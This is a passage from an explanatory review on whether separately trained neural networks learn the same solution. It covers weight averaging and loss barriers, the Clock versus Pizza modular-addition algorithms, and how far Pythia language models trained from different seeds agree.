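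Their explanation has two parts. The first is that the cross terms add up to the networks' own products, which they call commutativity. One can rewrite it as

$$(W_A-W_B)(h_A-h_B)=0.$$

The four products then reduce to $\frac{1}{2}(W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B)$, the average of what the next layer receives in the two networks. The second condition is that the ReLU units preserve this average, which happens whenever a unit's input has the same sign in both networks. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two conditions together imply the property.

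Commutativity also explains why matching algorithms help, since weight matching shrinks the difference in weights and activation matching shrinks the difference in features. But the product of these differences was far smaller than their individual sizes would suggest. The networks still differed considerably, though in ways that hardly interacted, so networks can match in this sense without being copies.

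Zhou and colleagues also fed the features of one network directly into the later layers of the other, and the combined network worked without the extra trained layer that stitching often needs. This is fairly direct evidence that such pairs pass compatible information from layer to layer.

### Two computations side by side

Averaging the weights of two networks can also work when the networks have nothing in common. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 200 units and no biases (constants added to a unit's weighted sum of inputs). $A$ uses only the first 100 units and $B$ only the last 100, and each has zero weights on the units it doesn't use.

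At the midpoint, each of the first 100 units has half the incoming weights it had in $A$, so it outputs half as much. Its outgoing weights are also half as large, so it contributes a quarter of what it did before. The same is true of $B$'s units. The cross terms are exactly zero, and the midpoint outputs

$$\frac{A(x)+B(x)}{4}.$$

Where $A$ and $B$ give the same class scores, the midpoint gives half those scores. This keeps the predicted class the same but makes the network less confident. With two classes, if the correct class leads by 4, the loss is 0.018. Halving the lead to 2 raises the loss to 0.127, and doubling the scores restores the original loss. Where $A$ and $B$ disagree, the midpoint predicts the class with the highest combined score, as an ensemble would.

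This calculation does not depend on how $A$ and $B$ reach their scores. $A$ could recognize boats by their shape and $B$ by the water around them. If both label every training image correctly, every mixture of the two does too.

The earlier model with two weights is even simpler. Its output depends linearly on the weights, so averaging the weights also averages the outputs. Lubana and colleagues remark that one can interpolate in this way between any two solutions of a linear system $y=Wx$, whatever attributes those solutions use.

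Idle units also provide an exception to their theorem that mechanisms of different complexity can't be linearly connected. The theorem covers a simplified ReLU network with fixed outgoing weights, so mixing the weights scales each unit's contribution only once. If $A$ and $B$ use separate units, a mixture outputs exactly $(1-t)A(x)+tB(x)$, and if both have zero loss, so does every mixture. This is true however complex the two mechanisms are, so the theorem can hold only for networks without idle units.

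The same trick removes the barrier in the earlier counterexample to Conjecture 1. Its two networks return $2|x|$ using incoming weights of (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2), and no ordering of the three units connects them. With three spare units, the weights can be written as (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −2), and every mixture of the two networks then returns $2|x|$.

### Connection by width alone

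Trained networks don't divide up their units this neatly, but very wide ones can come close. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of pairs of separately trained image classifiers without reordering any units. The averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width. At 16 times the standard width for plain networks and VGG-11, and 32 times for ResNet-20, it was only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Accuracy was still high when they randomly shuffled both networks' units before averaging, which is hard to explain if averaging works because the units match.

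The loss recovered only when the midpoint's class scores were multiplied by a constant fitted on a fifth of the test images. On the remaining images, the loss barrier was then between 0.013 and 0.087. So these networks are linearly connected only if one allows this correction.

Ito and colleagues call their explanation layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity:

$$f_\ell\big((1-t)A+tB\big) \;=\; (1-t)^\ell f_\ell(A) + t^\ell f_\ell(B).$$

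The example with 200 units has two layers of weights, so $\ell=2$. The correction is necessary because each further layer scales the features down again. At the midpoint of a network with four layers of weights, the scores are an eighth of the original networks' average.

The formula holds only if the ReLU units preserve sums, as before, and the cross terms vanish. Ito and colleagues call the second condition reciprocal orthogonality. They found that the cross terms shrank relative to a network's own products as the networks got wider, except at the first layer, where both networks receive the same image. In the widest VGG-11, more than 90% of the units in each hidden layer received almost no input compared with the units that received the most. When so few units receive substantial input, those units rarely overlap between two separate networks.

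They also checked whether the matching account could explain the result instead. Beyond the first layer, commutativity almost never held without reordering.

Moving a wide network in a random direction, by the distance that separates it from the other network, did almost no harm. But this tolerance wouldn't explain the low-loss path, because a random move of this size leaves the features nearly unchanged, while the other trained network has very different features. It also wouldn't explain why the midpoint needs its scores rescaled.

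The result depends on strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. When the coefficient was 0.0001 instead of the 0.003 used in the main experiments, the barriers for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 were large, and the cross terms no longer vanished. Strong decay seems to help by leaving most units inactive.

This may reconcile the result with *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025), which reports that adding two networks' weights works when the networks learned different tasks from nearly perpendicular inputs, but fails when they learned the same task. Those experiments mostly used a coefficient of 0.0001. Perpendicular inputs also remove one source of interference, since each network's first layer can be unresponsive to the other's inputs.

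### Reordering units to keep two networks apart

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, used reordering to separate two networks at smaller widths. For each hidden layer, they look for the reordering $P$ of $B$'s units that minimizes the average over inputs of

$$\|W_A P h_B\|^2 + \|W_B P^\top h_A\|^2 .$$

This is the total size of the cross terms. Roughly, the method moves $B$'s active units to positions where $A$'s are inactive, whereas matching puts similar units in the same position. Finding the best ordering is hard, so the method approximates it one layer at a time.

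The test accuracies of the midpoints were:

| Network and data | Original networks | No reordering | Weight matching | Reordered to reduce cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times standard width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-20, 32 times standard width, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

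VGG-11 needed no extra width at all. After rescaling, its loss was also slightly lower than the originals'.

On MNIST, accuracy is nearly preserved along the straight path between two networks whether their units are reordered to pair similar ones or to keep similar ones apart. A low-loss path under some reordering therefore doesn't show that the networks have corresponding parts. Such a path is better evidence of similarity if the ordering came from weight matching, which pairs similar units, than if it came from a method that optimizes only for low loss.

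Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai also combined networks trained on different tasks, one on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing. They reordered the units of one network, then added the two networks' weights. Adding avoids the shrinking that averaging causes, because each network's weights keep their full size. The combined network's scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of an ensemble of the two. This is strong evidence that one set of weights can hold two unrelated functions without much interference, but it isn't linear mode connectivity, since neither original network can do the other's task.

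### Barriers from fading signals

Unrelated networks can be connected, and similar networks can have a barrier between them for reasons unrelated to their algorithms. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) identified one such reason, called variance collapse.

After matching, each first-layer unit at the midpoint receives the average of what its two counterparts receive. If the counterparts' inputs have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

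$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

times the original. Perfectly matched units have $\rho=1$ and lose nothing. Jordan and colleagues found that $\rho$ was typically about 0.4, so the midpoint loses 30% of the variance.

The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance builds up with depth. In the last layers of the VGG and ResNet-50 midpoints, the variance had fallen more than tenfold. In a plain network of 35 layers, the last layers gave almost the same output for every image, so the network could no longer distinguish them.

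Their repair rescales and shifts each unit so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of its counterparts' means and standard deviations. With $\rho=0.4$ and equal variances, this multiplies a first-layer unit by $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, the more accurate version of the method measures the midpoint's statistics on about 5,000 training examples, without training the weights any further.

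For two matched ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the repair raised the midpoint's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. Nearly all of the accuracy barrier therefore came from the statistics of the activations. Adjusting two constants per unit would probably not have restored the accuracy if the two networks' algorithms had conflicted.

The type of normalization matters for the same reason. LayerNorm rescales the signal afresh for each input, while BatchNorm uses fixed statistics after training, which lets the shrinking build up. For ResNet-20 at eight times the standard width, the midpoint of two matched networks reached 90.3% accuracy with LayerNorm and only 32.3% with BatchNorm. The repair raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively. Ainsworth and colleagues had used LayerNorm in their ResNets, and Jordan and colleagues argue that this is why the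 earlier team could remove the barrier where previous researchers had failed.

The repair doesn't remove every barrier. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised the midpoint's accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, which is about 20 points below the original networks. The remaining gap could come from imperfect matching, too little width or real differences between the networks. The repair also changes the midpoint's weights, so the midpoint no longer lies on the straight line.

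The correlation of 0.4 means that a unit accounts for only about 16% (0.4²) of the variance of its matched partner, so even networks with a working midpoint can be far from copies of each other.

Kiss and colleagues found a different effect, a small gain in accuracy near the ends of the line between matched networks. They didn't measure activation statistics, but they showed that the gain depends on the other trained network, because moving the same distance in a random direction produced none. On average, the mixture near $A$ corrected about 60 of $A$'s errors on the test images. It agreed with $B$'s first choice on 41 of these and with an unrelated third network on 39, so it didn't simply adopt $B$'s answers.

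Its predicted probabilities also remained far from an ensemble's. Mixing matched networks can therefore do something other than average their outputs, and neither account alone explains the gain.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts are compatible with low loss at the midpoint and with the measurement that first supported the matching account. Both predict midpoint features in the direction of $h_A+h_B$, so the cosine similarity should be close to 1 either way. Checking whether ReLU units preserve sums doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because both require them to. Ito and colleagues also calculate that even two long lists of random numbers score about 0.93 on this check.

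The accounts do make different predictions about other measurements:

| Measurement | If the features match | If the computations run side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Cross terms at the midpoint | They add up to the networks' own products | They are close to zero |
| Size of the midpoint's features at layer $\ell$ | About the same as the average of the originals' features | Smaller than that average by a factor of $2^{\ell-1}$ |
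| Ratio of $A$'s features to $B$'s, a quarter of the way from $A$ to $B$ | 3 to 1 at every layer | $3^\ell$ to 1 |
| $A$'s features passed to $B$'s next layer | The combined network works | The next layer receives almost nothing |
| Units shuffled at random before averaging | The average fails | The average still works |

The cross terms are the most direct test, and computing them requires only the weights and features of the two original networks. Feature size is a less reliable test because normalization can hide the predicted shrinkage. Ito and colleagues saw this shrinkage in plain networks but not in VGG-11 or ResNet-20, which use BatchNorm.

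If the cross terms are close to zero, one can also try to separate the two computations by switching off the units that are active only in $A$. Suppose $A$ relies on a planted box and $B$ on the picture. If the midpoint runs both computations side by side, switching off $A$'s units should leave a network that ignores the box and still recognizes the picture. If the features match, the same units are active in both networks, so there should be few to switch off.

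## What reverse-engineered arithmetic networks show

Switching off a network's units tells us most when we already know what those units compute, and for most networks nobody knows. The best-studied exceptions are small networks trained on modular addition, the task from the grokking experiments. Several teams have worked out the computation inside these networks almost unit by unit. This makes it possible to compare the algorithms of two trained networks directly, but the teams still disagree about whether they are the same.

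### Adding angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, give the name Clock to the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer. It adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo $n$, and on a 12-hour clock it computes 9 + 5 as follows:

1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° per hour. The 9 is at 270° and the 5 at 150°. Written as a cosine and a sine, these points are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5).
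2. Add the angles, using the identities $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$ and $\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$. The result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°.
3. Score each candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer's score of 1 is only slightly above the next-highest score, 0.87, so trained networks use several circles with different frequencies. At frequency 5, each hour takes up 150° instead of 30°, so 2 and 3 are far apart and 3 scores −0.87. If the network adds the scores from frequencies 1 and 5, the right answer gets 2 and no other candidate gets more than 1.

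Step 2 has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. ReLU units are poorly suited to this because they add their inputs rather than multiplying them. Attention can do this multiplication because it multiplies information from one position by an attention weight that depends on another position.

### Adding points instead

Zhong and colleagues found a different method, which they named the Pizza algorithm, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to weight both inputs equally. The algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

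The midpoint between 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle at 210°, 0.5 from the center. The midpoint between 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is on the circle at 30°. These two directions are opposite, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through them. The midpoints of pairs that add up to 3 lie on another line, at 45°. The network therefore only has to determine which pair of thin, opposite slices contains the midpoint.

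Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, because 30° and 210° both double to 60°. For this the network can use absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The trick is the approximation

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t .$$

For 9 + 5 this gives 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18 instead of the exact value, 0.25. A similar calculation for the other coordinate gives 0.35 instead of 0.43. The point (0.18, 0.35) is at 63°, so the nearest hour is still 2.

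With $w=2\pi k/n$ for frequency $k$, the two algorithms give candidate $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the center, which makes the method weak when two numbers are nearly opposite. On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 3 are opposite, and so are 10 and 4, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center even though the answers are 0 and 2. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still be as low as 0.027.

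Using several circles mostly solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Both networks solve the whole task, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues used two other measures.

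Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a candidate answer's score responds to the same small change in the first number's embedding (its list of coordinates) and in the second's. Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the effects are identical. In Clock they generally differ, just as the slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction. The measure is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and candidate answers.

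Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by the score's spread among all pairs. In an ideal Pizza network, the difference completely determines the score, so the result is 0. In an ideal Clock network, the score never varies and the measure would be undefined, but a trained network has some leftover variation. If that variation is unrelated to $a-b$, the result is close to 1.

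| Measure | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.4% | 99.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

When each circle was analyzed separately, the Pizza formula also accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores. The Clock formula, though wrong for this network, still accounted for about 75% because the two formulas share a factor. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence on its own.

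### Attention strength and width

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. If $M$ is the ordinary attention matrix and $J$ a matrix of ones, their networks used

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J ,$$

with the attention rate $\alpha$ drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each run. At a width of 128, networks changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as the rate rose. In wider networks the change came at a higher rate. Their explanation is that extra width strengthens the layers of ReLU units more than it strengthens attention, which favors the algorithm that doesn't need multiplication.

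Some networks probably combine the two, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. Many fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that formed clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among transformers with two to four layers. The plots that show the sharp change leave out the networks without clear circles.

These experiments are better evidence about the effect of architecture than about the effect of random seeds. Both the attention rate and the starting weights varied between runs, and the attention rate accounts for most of the pattern. Whether two seeds of the same architecture can produce different algorithms depends on what happens near the boundary between algorithms and on how finely one distinguishes them.

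### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disputed that the networks had learned different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Sets of equally spaced numbers like these are called cosets.

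A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets, but a wave can approximate one. For example, a unit with frequency 17 might respond most strongly to 0. Because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, moving from 0 to 7 takes the wave through two full cycles and 1/59 of another. The unit therefore responds almost as strongly to 7 as to 0, slightly less to 14, and so on in steps of 7. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one of these sets, and the network outputs the number most consistent with all the frequencies.

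They estimate that about $\ln n$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough for at least an even chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than 15% of the highest possible score. For $n=59$, this means five frequencies. The derivation relies on approximations, but in their experiments the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, up to $n=4{,}999$ for plain networks.

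Most of the evidence concerns single units. In the scheme, a first-layer unit of frequency $f$ receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$:

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi f a}{n}+\phi^L\Big)+\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi f b}{n}+\phi^R\Big).$$

McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks for each combination of three architectures (Clock-type transformers, Pizza-type transformers and plain networks) and four widths. The formula fitted most first-layer units well, and the fit improved with width. In another experiment, they replaced units with fitted waves, using ten seeds for each setting of learning rate and weight decay. In most settings, the networks still got every answer right. They also trained 5,000 networks with $n=66$, a composite number, and found that the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

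They also offer an explanation for the unclear circles. Zhong and colleagues had looked for circles by plotting pairs of principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If the two components in a pair belong to different frequencies, the plot shows a looping curve, even though each frequency has its own circle.

This is good evidence that the networks all work with waves at a few frequencies, but whether they share an algorithm is more debatable. The definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any unit responding to a wave satisfies it, and McCracken and colleagues remark that their proof is simple because the definition is powerful. They also compare their scheme to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures, and accept that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could compute its parts. In an appendix, they place their scheme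 on the first of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description, which cover what problem a system solves, how it solves it and what physically carries out the steps. Clock and Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues described them, differ on the second level.

### The same disc in both networks

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, goes further and disputes that the Clock occurs in trained networks. It studies all the first-layer units that share a frequency as one group. For each pair of inputs, the group's values can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the points for all pairs form a shape.

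If every unit follows the wave formula, the points representing input pairs are likely to form one of only two shapes. When each unit's two phases are equal ($\phi^L=\phi^R$), the points form a flat disc. Each point on the disc is the sum of two points on a circle, which is the Pizza's representation. When the phases vary independently, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps $a$ and $b$ separate. The wave formula doesn't allow the Clock's representation, which would place all pairs with the same sum at one point on a circle.

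They then downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc. This is strong evidence that the supposed Clock network does not implement a pure Clock.

For a larger comparison, they trained 703 networks of each of four kinds, according to their appendix. Two kinds were the transformers with ordinary and with constant attention. The other two were plain ReLU networks, one that adds the two embeddings before its first layer and one that concatenates them. For every unit, they recorded the pair of inputs that activates it most. In the transformers and the networks that add the embeddings, most of these pairs had $a=b$, as equal phases predict. In the networks that concatenate them, the pairs were spread widely. The two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart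 on a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions, while each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the concatenating networks.

However, the study's own retest of the older measures doesn't show that the two kinds of transformer are nearly identical. The team computed gradient symmetricity for all 205,379 combinations of inputs and candidates, rather than for a random sample of 100. The two kinds overlapped, so the measure can't classify every network, but the distance between them was 0.77 on gradient symmetricity and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless describe the two as very close under all metrics.

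Another finding in their appendix may explain the gap. In transformers with ordinary attention, some first-layer units respond partly to a wave in $a+b$, which requires multiplication, so attention seems to perform a small part of the Clock's computation. That would also help explain why the accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' Clock network on a single circle didn't depend on how far apart the two inputs were, which a pure disc doesn't readily explain.

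### The same algorithm in circuits of different sizes

The disputes so far are about networks with different architectures. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied the seed and the learning rule, which is the method for computing how each weight should change. They trained a plain ReLU network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on addition modulo 31.

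They use "algorithm" for the wave-based computation and "circuit" for how the network spreads it over its units. In their checks, every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same algorithm, but not the same circuit. With the standard rule, backpropagation with Adam, about 154 of the 256 first-layer units carried the computation. When they rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every unit, the number rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Circuit size varied little between seeds.

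To test whether the networks agreed, they compared the scores that different runs gave to every candidate for every sum:

| Comparison | Correlation of scores | Similarity of first-layer activity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, different seeds | 0.446 | 0.57 |
| Standard rule and equal-sized gradients | within 0.427–0.467 | 0.69 |
| Equal-sized gradients, different seeds | not given | 0.74 |

(The last column is centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. It runs from 0 to 1. The range in the second row covers all their comparisons between rules in this experiment, including one with a rule called deep feedback control.)

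Scores from eight other optimizers correlated with those from the standard rule at between 0.34 and 0.46. In the same experiment, scores from different seeds of the standard rule correlated at 0.41, so changing the learning rule made the scores differ about as much as changing the seed did.

Differences in frequency could explain much of why networks that run the same algorithm have a correlation of only 0.446. For $n=31$ there are 15 possible frequencies, and waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. Suppose two perfect networks each use seven frequencies at equal strength. If they have none in common, their scores have a correlation of 0, even though both follow the same steps. If their frequencies are random, they share 3.3 on average, which gives a correlation of 0.47. Real networks use their frequencies unequally, and the wave formula accounts for only 57% of the variation in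 the standard network's scores, so the close match between 0.47 and 0.446 is partly luck. The calculation still shows that a modest correlation between two networks is poor evidence that their algorithms differ.

Sager and colleagues also checked for the Pizza using distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run, far above their dividing line of 0.6. But their networks have no attention, which was supposed to supply the Clock's multiplication. These networks take the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks of that type also have high distance irrelevance while forming a torus. A high value can therefore rule out a Pizza, but it doesn't establish a Clock.

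Two networks with the same algorithm but different circuit sizes can respond quite differently to damage and further training. The networks that spread the computation over more units were more robust when the researchers deleted units at random. The concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been nearly idle.

### Composing permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine permutations. Given two shuffles of five cards, for example, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Permutations and modular addition are both examples of mathematical groups.

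As McCracken and colleagues recount, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks solve all such tasks the same way. In their account, the network represents each element of the group as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and selects the candidate whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions, and concluded that these networks use cosets instead.

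For five cards, one coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. A unit could detect that the first shuffle moves the top card to fourth place and that the second moves the fourth card to third. Its output would then count as evidence for all 24 shuffles in that coset. Combining enough facts of this kind leaves only one possible shuffle.

McCracken and colleagues treat the later study as a refutation of the earlier one, though they have a stake in this because cosets fit their own scheme. The two readings are also more similar than they sound. Any function that takes a single value on each coset is a weighted sum of entries from a limited set of the group's matrices. So a network that works with cosets will show traces of the matrices in its weights, and finding those traces doesn't prove that the network multiplies matrices. Deciding between the readings requires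 following the network's intermediate steps.

Chughtai and colleagues also found that the matrices a network learns, and the order in which it learns them, vary from run to run. The choice of matrices corresponds to the choice of frequencies in modular addition.

### Choosing a level of description

Much of the disagreement is about how much detail belongs to an algorithm. For modular addition the levels come apart:

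| Level of description | Do separately trained networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Which frequencies they use | Often not, even with the same architecture |
| How many units carry the computation | Mostly across seeds, but not across learning rules |
| How the first layer combines the two numbers | It depends on the architecture, and researchers dispute by how much |
| Scores built from waves in $a+b-c$ | Yes, approximately |
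| Narrowing the answer down with approximate cosets | Yes, in all the architectures tested |

Two networks can match on one row and differ on another. Networks trained from different seeds can have circuits of the same size but with different frequencies, and networks trained with different learning rules can have the same wave formula but circuits of different sizes.

Differences in frequency choice are the easiest to dismiss. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can use almost any prescribed frequencies when the modulus is an odd prime. If the phases are random, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

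Multiplying a network's input and output labels by the same constant $d$ can also change one set of frequencies into another. This relabeling preserves addition, because $da+db=d(a+b)$. With $n=59$ and $d=7$, for example, it turns a circle of frequency 17 into a circle of frequency 1. The relabeled network has the same loss on the full addition table and goes through the same steps.

The relabeling is a symmetry of the task rather than of the architecture, so methods that align networks by reordering hidden units don't search for it. Reordering generally can't turn units with one set of frequencies into units with another. Modular addition therefore has minima that can reasonably be called copies of one solution, even though the usual alignment methods can't match them.

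The difference between Clock and Pizza networks is harder to dismiss, because they make different mistakes. If all but one circle is removed, a Pizza network fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the remaining circle, but a Clock network doesn't. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes both, so predicting how a damaged or altered network will fail requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza.

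### A test for equivalent interpretations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test for sameness without first writing down the algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one of them also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the test uses a sample:

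1. Take two networks and find the parts of each that don't affect its behavior on the task.
2. Change or remove some of those parts. This produces variants that should still have the same interpretation as the original.
3. Compare internal representations. Check whether a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set of representations into the other more accurately.
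4. Repeat many times, in both directions.

If the two networks share an interpretation, the other network should be closer about as often as the variant is, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They calibrated the test on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two count duplicates. With 100 variants of each algorithm, networks that shared an algorithm scored high. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the test also gives some idea of how different two algorithms are.

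Sun and Toneva also measured congruity between language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only speculate about why.

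The test still requires choosing a level of description, as Sun and Toneva show with two extremes. If an interpretation includes every detail of the circuit, only one set of weights implements it, so no two different networks are equivalent. If it includes only inputs and outputs, all networks that solve the task are equivalent. Their bounds also imply that similar representations are weaker evidence of equivalence when the interpretation is more abstract, which is a problem for any claim as broad as the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

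How one makes the variants determines the level at which the test compares networks. Variants of an addition network that uses frequency 3 would still use frequency 3, because the test changes only parts that don't matter. No linear map converts a circle of frequency 3 into one of frequency 5, so the test would probably count two seeds with different frequencies as different, though every team in the Clock and Pizza dispute would call them the same. For the test to count them as the same, the variants would have to include relabeled networks.

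### The missing barrier measurement

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the loss barrier between Clock and Pizza networks. The closest result is in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), where Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues found a curved path between separately trained transformers that add modulo 97. Loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% along the path, and ten repetitions gave similar results. The researchers conjecture that all the low-loss weights for this task form one connected region. Separately trained networks often use different frequencies, so such paths probably connect different circuits, but the researchers did not classify the networks as Clock or Pizza.

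A typical Clock is trained at an attention rate of 1, and a typical Pizza at 0. Because the attention rate is part of the architecture rather than one of the weights, the two networks are minima of different loss landscapes. Measuring the barrier fairly would therefore require two networks with the same width and the same attention rate, near the transition between the two algorithms. Their frequencies should also match, perhaps after relabeling, because otherwise a barrier might reflect only the difference in frequencies.

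The result would test Lubana and colleagues' Conjecture 1 on networks that training produces. Both networks get every sum right, so a barrier that remained under the best possible alignment would refute the conjecture.

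## How far language models trained from different seeds agree

Researchers can write out the algorithm of a small addition network, but not of a whole language model. They therefore compare language models trained from different seeds using partial evidence: what the models predict, which internal parts recur, and which rules the models follow on unfamiliar inputs.

Much of this evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia originally had one training run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of fifty runs. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints (copies of the weights at different stages of training), so other teams can follow how the models developed. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. Van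 der Wal and colleagues note that another group trained ten models with 7 billion weights each from different seeds but did not release the checkpoints.

On standard multiple-choice tests, models of the same size usually get similar scores but often choose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree 62.5% of the time. These small models get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement probably comes from different guesses rather than different methods.

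### How predictions diverge and reconverge

Multiple-choice answers hide most of what a language model predicts. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that Pythia models give to the next token. For two seeds with predictions $p$ and $q$ after the same text, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

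$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where $w$ runs over every possible next token. The result is zero if the predictions are identical. If one model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, it is 0.37. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
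| Uniform | 0 to 16 | All tokens get nearly equal probability, so the seeds differ little |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | The models learn how common each token is and mostly ignore context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | The models start to use context, and their predictions move apart |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Predictions become more similar again, faster in larger models |

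The third phase is odd because the models agree less with each other even though their loss keeps falling. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1% in each of two contexts. One then learns the first context and raises the right word's probability there to 50%, while the other does the same in the second context. Both models have improved, but they now disagree in both contexts.

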